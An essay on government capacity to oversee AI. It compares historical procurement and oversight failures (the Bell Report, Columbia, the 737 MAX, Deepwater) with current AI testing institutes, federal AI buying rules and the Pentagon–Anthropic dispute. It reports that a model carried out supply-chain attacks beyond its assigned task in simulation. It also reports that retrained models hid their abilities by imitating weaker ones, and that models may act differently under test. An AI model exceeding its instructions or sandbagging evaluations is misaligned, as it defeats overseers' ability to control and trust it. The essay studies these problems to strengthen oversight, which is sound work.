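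The larger limitation is that every fault in the study already had a test. Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such clear measure of success. An AI system might produce a convincing case that its successor is safe, with a mistake that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then go ahead with false confidence. This could happen even if the system was trying to help, so detecting deliberate cheating would not prevent it.

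AI will therefore probably reduce the need for people who devise and run routine experiments before it reduces the need for people who decide what to test. Someone still has to recognise a new kind of failure, build a fair test for it and notice when a good score is misleading. These tasks require experienced researchers, who are already the hardest to hire. Meanwhile, the many beginners in the fellowships may lose some of the routine work they would have learned from.

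Automating safety research could still help a government that cannot persuade enough specialists to move. Barnett and Scher's open questions for a US national project include which safety research it should have ready to hand over to AI systems. An agency with a few dozen experienced people and plenty of computing power might supervise work that once needed hundreds. But it would depend on a company for the AI doing the research unless it could build a comparable AI itself.

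## Whether a government can judge systems it does not build

An informed buyer has enough technical skill of its own to specify what it wants, test what it receives and refuse what falls short. British nuclear regulators call such a buyer an "intelligent customer". A government needs the same skills even when it buys nothing, because an official who approves a model or relies on a company's safety report is also judging someone else's work.

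Some supporters of public AI think a government cannot keep these skills for long unless it also builds AI systems. If an engineer who has trained models joins an oversight office, her knowledge stays useful for a few years, but methods change and she no longer sees new failures first-hand. Ambitious engineers prefer to work where the interesting problems are, so her successor will probably have less experience. Eventually nobody in the office can tell a strong applicant from a weak one, so the office cannot regain the lost skills by hiring.

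Critics of this argument can point out that people often judge what they cannot make. Testing is a separate skill that improves with practice. Both sides agree that an overseer needs some hands-on work but disagree about whether it has to include building the product. The US government has faced this problem with military research, spacecraft and airliners.

### The Bell Report of 1962

In the late 1930s the US government spent about $100 million a year on research and development. By 1962 it spent more than $10 billion, and outside institutions did over 80% of the work. President Kennedy asked David Bell, his budget director, to review the arrangement. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report, drew on questionnaires and on interviews at 28 laboratories and other sites. Bell signed it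 with the heads of the Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agencies that paid for most of the research.

The signatories thought contracts were the best way to use the country's talent, so they did not want the government to take the work back. But they insisted that full-time officials decide what to develop, supervise the work and evaluate the results. The officials needed enough skill that "outside technical advice does not become de facto technical decisionmaking". The signatories thought that the Defense Department in particular had come dangerously close to letting contractors' employees do the work of senior officials. They wanted the government to be a "sophisticated buyer" that knew what it wanted and how to get it.

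The signatories attributed the decline of the government's own laboratories to much more than pay. Contractors offered better salaries and facilities, but they also received the more interesting assignments, which left routine work for government scientists. Government scientists also had to evaluate the growing number of contractors and train some of the contractors' less skilled staff. They got no extra colleagues to help, so they had less time for research. Contractors' scientists could often advise senior officials directly, while government scientists had to go through their superiors. And since an agency could always hire a contractor, it had little reason to fix its own laboratory. The signatories warned that even if each contract was sensible, together they could erode the government's ability to manage research.

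The Bureau of the Budget also wrote that officials who lack good technical criteria tend to check whether a contractor followed administrative and financial procedures. An AI regulator could do the same. It might confirm that a company had filed its safety report on time and covered every required topic, without being able to judge whether the tests were any good.

The signatories recommended more challenging work for government laboratories, more authority for their directors and higher salaries. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the President of the Senate*, urged Congress to act on pay that year. The Defense Science Board (1962), a panel that advises the Pentagon, approved a study that largely agreed with the Bell Report. At a congressional hearing in July, Bell also argued for letting government and contractors do some of the same work. He said the government learns only during development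 which skills it must keep, according to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), a post on a defence procurement blog.

The Bell Report is good evidence of what worried senior officials, but it does not measure how many bad decisions resulted. Some of the signatories also had an interest in better pay for their own staff. Acquisition Talk mentions a 1966 review, Project Hindsight, that rated government laboratories as comparable to industry, so the decline was either milder than Bell feared or partly reversible. The same post argues that the reforms did not last. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had signed the report, introduced a budgeting system that favoured a single best design from an outside contractor and ended the in-house organisations' separate budgets.

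### NASA and the loss of Columbia

NASA relied on contractors from the beginning. A speaker at an early NASA conference described a policy of limiting in-house work mainly to supervising, integrating and administering contracts. But the supervisors were unusually well qualified. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) credits Apollo-era NASA with hands-on engineering experience and the in-house technical ability to oversee contractors. NASA could therefore judge what it was buying, even though outside companies did most of the building.

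The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The accident investigation board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Over the previous decade, the shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power. NASA's leaders responded by cutting staff and giving contractors more responsibilities, including safety oversight.

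| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Contractors' employees for each NASA employee | 7.0 | 9.2 | +32% |

The number of employees on the programme at NASA headquarters fell from 120 to 12. IFPTE, a union representing NASA engineers, complained that contractors had taken over the hands-on work and that young employees had too few mentors to teach them how to oversee a contract. The union had an interest in keeping the work in-house, but its description closely matches the decline Bell had warned about.

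During Columbia's last flight, engineers at Boeing, a contractor, used a computer program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had hit the shuttle during launch. Crater's test data came from debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam, and the engineers had little experience with the program. NASA's managers accepted their reassuring conclusion. A manager who had used such programs might have asked whether Crater could give a useful estimate for so large an object.

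But lack of skill is only part of the explanation. Some of NASA's own engineers suspected serious damage and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the programme's safety staff had stayed silent about foam strikes for years, although their job was to provide "checks and balances". There was a similar problem before the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. Engineers at the contractor that made its booster rockets argued against the launch, and investigators found that NASA had required the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

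In both accidents, someone close to the work had good reason to worry but could not stop it. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the Columbia board wanted NASA to set up an independent engineering authority. A government that hires excellent people to test AI likewise has to decide whom they can overrule. If they report to an official who has promised a launch date, their skill may make little difference.

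### Boeing, the FAA and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that US airliners are safe, though it has never built one. It has long relied on manufacturers' employees for some of the checking. Under the system in force since 2009, a company sets up a unit whose members act for the FAA while the company pays and manages them. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff.

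The 737 MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018, and again in March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly and the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had first described a weaker version. It later allowed MCAS to move the horizontal tail about four times as far in a single step, but did not update the safety assessment that FAA engineers had been using. Meanwhile, the FAA went from delegating 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules to delegating 79 of 91 to Boeing by late 2016.

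A committee of the House of Representatives published its own investigation in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also criticised FAA managers who had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers on other safety questions.

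If the FAA had built airliners, it might have had better engineers, but they would still have needed to learn that MCAS had changed. The agency missed the change because it delegated most of the checking and relied on Boeing to report important changes. In December 2020 Congress responded by giving the FAA more control over whom companies appoint to act for it and by forbidding companies to interfere with those appointees' decisions.

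The FAA's earlier record also counts against the view that only a builder can judge a system. For about nine years before April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a large US airline, and most of the aircraft had gone through some form of delegated certification. However, aviation regulators have detailed standards and evidence from decades of crashes. AI regulators have neither, so they need to rely more on their own judgement.

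### What the UK institute has found without building

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay its release. Its staff test whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether the models might escape human control.

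The institute does not train frontier models, but its staff write testing software, build practice computer networks, look for ways around companies' safeguards and retrain existing models for experiments. This work gives them much of the hands-on experience that the Bell Report warned government scientists were losing.

One of the institute's practice networks imitates a company's computer systems. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had finished. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

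Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do the task, but too few to estimate precisely how reliably. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. The network also had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show whether Mythos could break into a well-defended company.

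In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulation without being asked. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software or a service that other people rely on. A pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs of a full simulation, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model exceeded its instructions, this result is more directly relevant to the loss of human control than the network test, which measured what a model could do when instructed.

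The institute could do this work only because OpenAI gave it the model before release and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. Companies give this access voluntarily. A company that disliked the institute's findings could give it less time with a later model or leave the classifiers on, and the institute would have no legal power to demand fuller access.

These results are good evidence that a public body can discover important facts about models it did not build, but weaker evidence that it can keep doing so. The institute is only about three years old and recruited some of its senior researchers from AI companies, whereas Bell and his colleagues described a decline over at least a decade. Avoiding a similar decline will depend on continuing to replace people who leave for better-paid jobs with others who know the newest models.

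### The US centre under pressure

The US counterpart is smaller and much less stable. It belongs to the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Most leading developers are based in the US, which has the smaller testing body.

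The centre has also lost experienced people. In April its new director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress began asking why. The Associated Press also reports that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

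Two former officials told Garance Burke of the Associated Press that officials at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money.

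A better-funded centre might run more tests and still be unable to publish the most worrying results. Publication matters for public trust and also for the quality of the work, because outside researchers cannot correct a flawed test they have never seen. The Columbia case is also relevant, since NASA's safety staff belonged to the organisation whose schedule they were supposed to question.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should develop their ability to test models before they know which rules they will want, because testing institutions take a long time to build. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the work would hardly slow the companies. This is a persuasive argument for stable funding, since a testing centre that loses its staff in a quiet year cannot quickly replace them when a dangerous model appears.

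### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies a larger part in testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides whether each model qualifies after consulting other officials.

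The order also told officials to design a voluntary arrangement with developers:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

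This part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It adds that the order does not make clear what resources the agencies will have for developing the benchmark. But the administration has sometimes used more force. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the new arrangement a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the government had still not published the arrangement.

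The NSA is in some ways the kind of informed buyer Bell wanted. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they can judge an AI system's attack from experience. They have less reason to be experts in how companies train models or why a model might disobey its users. The order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model dangerous in other ways could fall below the threshold.

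The agency also has two roles that most safety systems keep separate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark misses an important kind of attack, its designers are the least likely to notice, and secrecy prevents most outsiders from checking. The NSA may also want to use a capable model in its own operations, which gives it an interest in the review's outcome.

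Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, the category that includes Los Alamos, as outside assessors. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a MITRE centre for national security engineering, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined.

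The proposal would put a second group of experts between the developer and the NSA, which is a clear improvement. The centres would be independent of the companies but much less so of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. In 1962, when Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE were still fairly new, Bell and his colleagues warned that the managers of non-profit organisations also have a strong interest in keeping them going, and that close control by an agency could make advice less objective.

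The centres would also need people who know frontier models, and would have to compete with the companies and CAISSI to hire them. Experience with ordinary software security would help with the cyber benchmark but would not be enough to judge whether a model was hiding an ability.

A different proposal would use private auditors under public supervision. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that choose to join, and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could then not pick a lenient firm, as it can when it selects its own embedded evaluators. Garcia and Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, think this has become more important because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But to accredit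 auditors sensibly, the clearinghouse would also need staff who know enough to recognise a good audit.

### What tests can and cannot detect

Outside tests are best at showing that a model has an ability or a fault. When Mythos took over the practice network, the result was valid whether or not the testers understood how Anthropic had trained the model. Testers can also compare successive models and find ways around safeguards. A success in any of these tasks is informative even if the tester's methods are imperfect.

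Testers also have to look at how a model reaches its result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking is correct would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. To find it, testers have to read the full record of the agent's actions, which takes far more time and skill.

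It is much harder to show that a fault is absent, especially if it is rare. If a fault appears in a fraction p of uses, and the tests are independent and resemble real use, the chance that n tests reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten tests have a 48% chance of finding a fault that appears in 6.3% of runs, and 50 tests have a 96% chance. Even 1,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of finding a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. Yet a million uses would produce about 100 cases of that rarer fault, and the evidence would be in the company's own records.

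More tests do not solve the problem if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 the UK institute examined a related danger by dividing researchers into two teams. One team retrained several models, some of which learned to hide their abilities, and the other tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Questioning the models often failed because a model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. Further training on the tasks was better at revealing hidden abilities, but it requires much deeper access than a customer has.

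A tester with this access sees the model only as it is during the test. The company may later retrain it, give it new tools or remove a safeguard, much as Boeing changed MCAS after describing it to the FAA. An agreement to test a model therefore needs to require the company to report later changes and give the government the right to test again. Neither requires the government to build anything, but someone on its staff has to know which changes are important.

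Tests also give limited help with causes and remedies. The UK institute could measure how often Astra attacked targets outside its task, but it would need OpenAI's training data and records to find out why. If OpenAI retrained the model and the rate fell to zero, the company might have removed the tendency, or it might have taught the model to avoid attacks only in situations that resemble the test. People who have trained models know better where to look for the difference, but even they would need to examine the training run.

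## How procurement builds or drains safety expertise

Testers need the company's consent to examine a training run or to try a model with its safeguards off. A government customer can make this consent a condition of the sale. Many officials also first encounter AI through procurement, the process by which a government specifies, buys, tests and accepts what it needs. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes Senator Gary Peters as saying in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Experts think the share is higher in state and local government. How much officials learn from these purchases depends largely on the contract.

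### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants an AI system to read new claims and flag the urgent ones. If the system misses an urgent claim, a seriously ill person may wait months for money.

The agency starts by writing the requirement, which means defining "urgent" and deciding how many urgent claims the system may miss. Officials who work this out with experienced claims examiners learn which mistakes do the most harm. If the contract's performance standard requires the system to flag 95% of urgent claims, measured on the agency's own past cases, the agency has to collect and study those cases, so the knowledge stays with the buyer. If the contract requires only "state-of-the-art triage", the seller decides what counts as good. Some purchases skip this step. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* notes that AI proposals may bypass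 the usual bidding process in local governments, and asks who there has the capacity and leverage to manage the risks.

The published criteria for choosing a supplier determine what the agency learns. Officials can see and compare the systems' mistakes if every bidder has to process the same few hundred old claims. When companies compete on price and written proposals, officials mostly find out how well each company writes. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns against favouring the cheapest AI over products that are more accurate, rigorous and transparent. An agency that chooses on price also has little reason to learn which products are better in these ways.

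The contract should also cover data rights and testing access. Claims examiners will correct the system thousands of times a year, and those corrections will become the best record of how it fails. Unless the contract gives the agency these corrections, the seller may keep them, use them to improve its product for other customers and charge the agency for a summary. The access clause should specify whether the agency can read the system's logs, bring in outside testers and publish what they find. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results.

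Acceptance testing takes place before the agency pays in full. If the seller runs the test, the agency receives a score. If agency staff run it on claims the seller has never seen, they also learn which cases the system gets wrong. The acceptance clause determines who runs the test, and it also has to specify the test's size. A system that catches only 90% of urgent claims in the long run has a 39% chance of catching at least 19 out of 20 in a test, and so appearing to meet the 95% standard. With 100 urgent claims, its chance of catching at least 95 falls to 6%. However, a system that catches exactly 95% in the long run would fail the larger test about 38% of the time, so a competent seller will ask for some margin. An agency with nobody who can do this calculation will probably accept the seller's proposal.

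After delivery, the seller will update the system, perhaps by replacing the underlying model. A change clause can require the seller to announce each update and keep the old version running until the new one has passed the agency's tests. Without such a clause, the agency's knowledge of the system goes out of date, and only the seller knows what has changed.

Finally, the agency may want to leave the seller. The exit clause determines whether the agency receives its data in a usable format and whether the seller has to help a successor take over. By then, many examiners may have stopped reading claims themselves, so the agency cannot simply return to the old method. It can test a competitor's product within days if it has kept its test cases and corrections, but if it has left them with the seller, it may have to accept a higher price.

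No contract can specify every quality the agency cares about, and even a good clause is useless if nobody invokes it. For example, an agency can use its right to retest a system after an update only if it employs someone who can do the testing. Procurement therefore builds expertise mainly in agencies that already have some, which is the informed-buyer problem Bell and his colleagues described in 1962.

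### Policy choices inside the product

The agency in this example also has to decide whether it is worse to miss one urgent claim or to flag ten ordinary ones. That is a public policy question, although it may look like a software setting. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that governments often hand such choices to vendors without noticing. When Mulligan (2021) presented the article as a lecture under the same title, she described systems that replace the discretion of policymakers and front-line staff with an opaque logic unlike an agency's own reasoning.

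The designers of a tool that judges used in sentencing had to decide how a defendant's gender should affect the result. Women reoffend less often than men on average, so a tool that ignores gender may overstate the risk for women, while one that includes it treats two people with the same record differently. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* says it was not evident that the state had deliberated about this choice, and that the evidence suggested the vendor had made it.

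US administrative law generally requires agencies to give reasons for important policy decisions and forbids arbitrary ones. Mulligan and Bamberger think agencies fall short of these requirements when they treat a system full of policy choices as an ordinary purchase. *Procurement As Policy* (2019) recommends a process that makes such choices visible to the public and politicians. It also recommends "contestable design", which exposes the settings that involve value judgements and keeps people involved as the system changes.

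Building the system in-house would not automatically solve this, because a government programmer can also choose a threshold without telling anyone. But the programmer's superiors can ask about it and order a change, whereas a vendor may call the threshold a trade secret. A contract can give the agency similar power by requiring the vendor to disclose every such setting and let officials change it. Officials who have to choose the settings will also learn more about the system than those who only receive its output.

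### Deepwater and Future Combat Systems

The US government has also hired contractors to manage whole programmes. In two military programmes of the early 2000s, contractors called "lead systems integrators" helped define what the government needed, chose the equipment and supervised the other suppliers.

The Coast Guard's Deepwater programme, which began in 2002, was meant to replace or modernise its ships, aircraft and communications. The Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman as integrator. One early project lengthened old patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The hulls of the converted boats buckled, and in November 2006 the Coast Guard withdrew all eight from service after spending nearly $100 million on them.

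In 2007 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who audits the Coast Guard, reported that the design of the new National Security Cutter was too weak to last the intended 30 years at sea. The Coast Guard's own engineers had raised concerns before construction started, but under the contract they were mostly advisers, and the programme went ahead. The inspector general found that the contract had given the contractor so much authority that the Coast Guard was reluctant to influence the design of its own ships.

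In 2007 the Coast Guard took back the lead role in Deepwater, then struggled to fill the technical and purchasing posts this required. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2011 that the program could cost $29.3 billion, up from about $17 billion in the original plan. Part of the increase came from duties the Coast Guard acquired after the attacks of September 2001, so poor oversight does not explain all of it.

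The Army's Future Combat Systems, a still larger programme, was meant to link new armoured vehicles, drones and sensors through a single network, with Boeing and its partner SAIC as integrator. The GAO reported in 2007 that the Army had chosen this arrangement because it doubted that its own workforce could manage such a complicated programme. The GAO warned that making decisions jointly with the contractor would give the Army a stake in them and make it less able to judge the results. The contract required only the contractor's best efforts, and allowed it to earn most of its fee before anyone had shown that the whole system worked. The estimated cost rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to more than $160 billion. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009 after spending roughly $18 billion.

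Future Combat Systems also relied on immature technology, and an expert Army team might have failed too. But that team could have recognised the technology problem earlier, and would have had no fee at stake. Congress has since largely forbidden both services to hire private lead systems integrators. An agency could recreate the arrangement if it asked an AI developer to plan its AI strategy, choose the models and report on their safety, particularly if the developer could choose its own models.

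### The federal rules on buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued the main rules in two memoranda in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, covers the use of AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it during use and train its operators. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

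The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases under solicitations issued since the autumn of 2025. It directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor and evaluate a system throughout its life and require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features. Vendors may not train commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. To avoid lock-in to a single vendor, contracts should provide for the transfer of knowledge, data and models, with clear licences and prices. A third memorandum, from December 2025, requires agencies buying language models to ask for basic documentation and include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality.

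These rules address most of the steps in the disability example, but they are weak on testing access. If an agency cannot see a model's code, weights or data, M-25-21 lets it query the model and observe the answers, or send test data to the vendor and receive the results. This concession is practical, since few vendors would give their weights to a benefits office. But when the vendor runs the test, the agency's staff get little practice. The memoranda also cannot supply the people who would receive a departing vendor's knowledge.

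Neither of the April memoranda applies to national security systems, where mistakes may do the most damage. The Pentagon has its own policy. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic already had a contract with different terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could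 not enforce these two limits technically, because once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not see how officials used it, alter it or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company dropped most but kept those two. Dario Amodei explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

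Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the California court later observed that these threats were inconsistent, since they treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

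Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment for one of them while still negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's regulations assigned that job to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

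Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. Judge Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation on 26 March, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to the law firm Jones Walker. On 8 April the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

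| | First designation (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second designation (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
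| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, but found no articulable reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also noted that the government's explanation had changed. Michael first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not, the government argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" update.

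The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the first law, but it read the second law more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He did not doubt the company's good intentions, and found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the ruling lets the government designate as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike, even if those restrictions are lawful and applied in good faith, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the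 Anthropic Ban*.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other agencies remain free to buy it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. The request was then still pending.

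### Who should set the limits

MeriTalk quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that military authority belongs to "the Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company". Voters can remove a President, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but the public has no such power over a company's board. If each supplier chose which lawful operations its product could support, military policy would depend partly on contract terms that no legislature had debated. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time when it wanted an exception, an arrangement few commanders would accept. Mulligan and Bamberger's argument gives the government some support here, because a vendor can set policy through its terms of use.

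Anthropic's best reply is that a use can be lawful and still be unsafe. An aircraft manufacturer can tell an air force how much weight a wing can bear without having a veto over its missions. Anthropic raised this kind of objection to autonomous weapons. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and its engineers were well placed to know. The Pentagon could partly check this, because its own staff and cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, without Anthropic's supervision.

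Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was only partly technical. It worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, but it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI now makes possible. Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on the legal question, even if they are right. The company may still decline to sell, as any supplier may, unless the government compels the sale under the Defense Production Act. If the company declines, the government can buy elsewhere, provided another supplier has a good enough model.

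A contract could treat limits based on a model's reliability differently from limits based on the supplier's values. For a reliability limit, the supplier would present its evidence, the buyer's testers would try to reproduce it, and a named official would have to sign any decision to override the limit. Both sides would learn about the model, and there would be a record if the model failed. A limit based on values would be open to ordinary negotiation, with no penalty beyond losing the contract. In the actual dispute, the government made little use of the relevant expertise it had. The official in charge of the negotiation wrote the risk assessment, and the administrative record did not discuss the Pentagon's own ability to test each model.

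### Lessons for other suppliers' safety staff

Safety specialists at other companies could reasonably conclude that giving a customer a safety warning is expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if restored, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A manager aware of this may ask staff to soften a finding or leave it out of the documents that go to the Pentagon. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised such concerns gives companies another reason to stay quiet. A buyer that prefers the suppliers that object least will learn less about how its systems fail.

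The D.C. Circuit's ruling also affects design. Training a model to refuse certain tasks is an ordinary safety method, but the court treated it as a form of manipulation that can justify a ban. According to the National Law Review, the same reasoning could cover routine features, such as a supplier's ability to push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A cautious engineer might respond by putting limits only in the contract, where the customer can see them but the model will not enforce them. A better response would be to tell the customer exactly which tasks the model has been trained to refuse, so that nobody discovers this during an operation.

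The case may also encourage some staff. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, in their personal capacities. A company that stands by its safety staff may find it easier to hire more of them. Nobody has yet measured whether specialists at other suppliers now speak up less, and the courts' final ruling will probably influence them more than the threats did.

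### Buying tests from Scale AI

A government can also get the tests themselves from a company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions released on 28 October by Scale AI, which builds tools for testing AI. Scale made it with CAISSI, the small US testing centre. Their agreement, announced in February 2025, is for joint research rather than an ordinary purchase, but it raises the same question of who keeps the knowledge.

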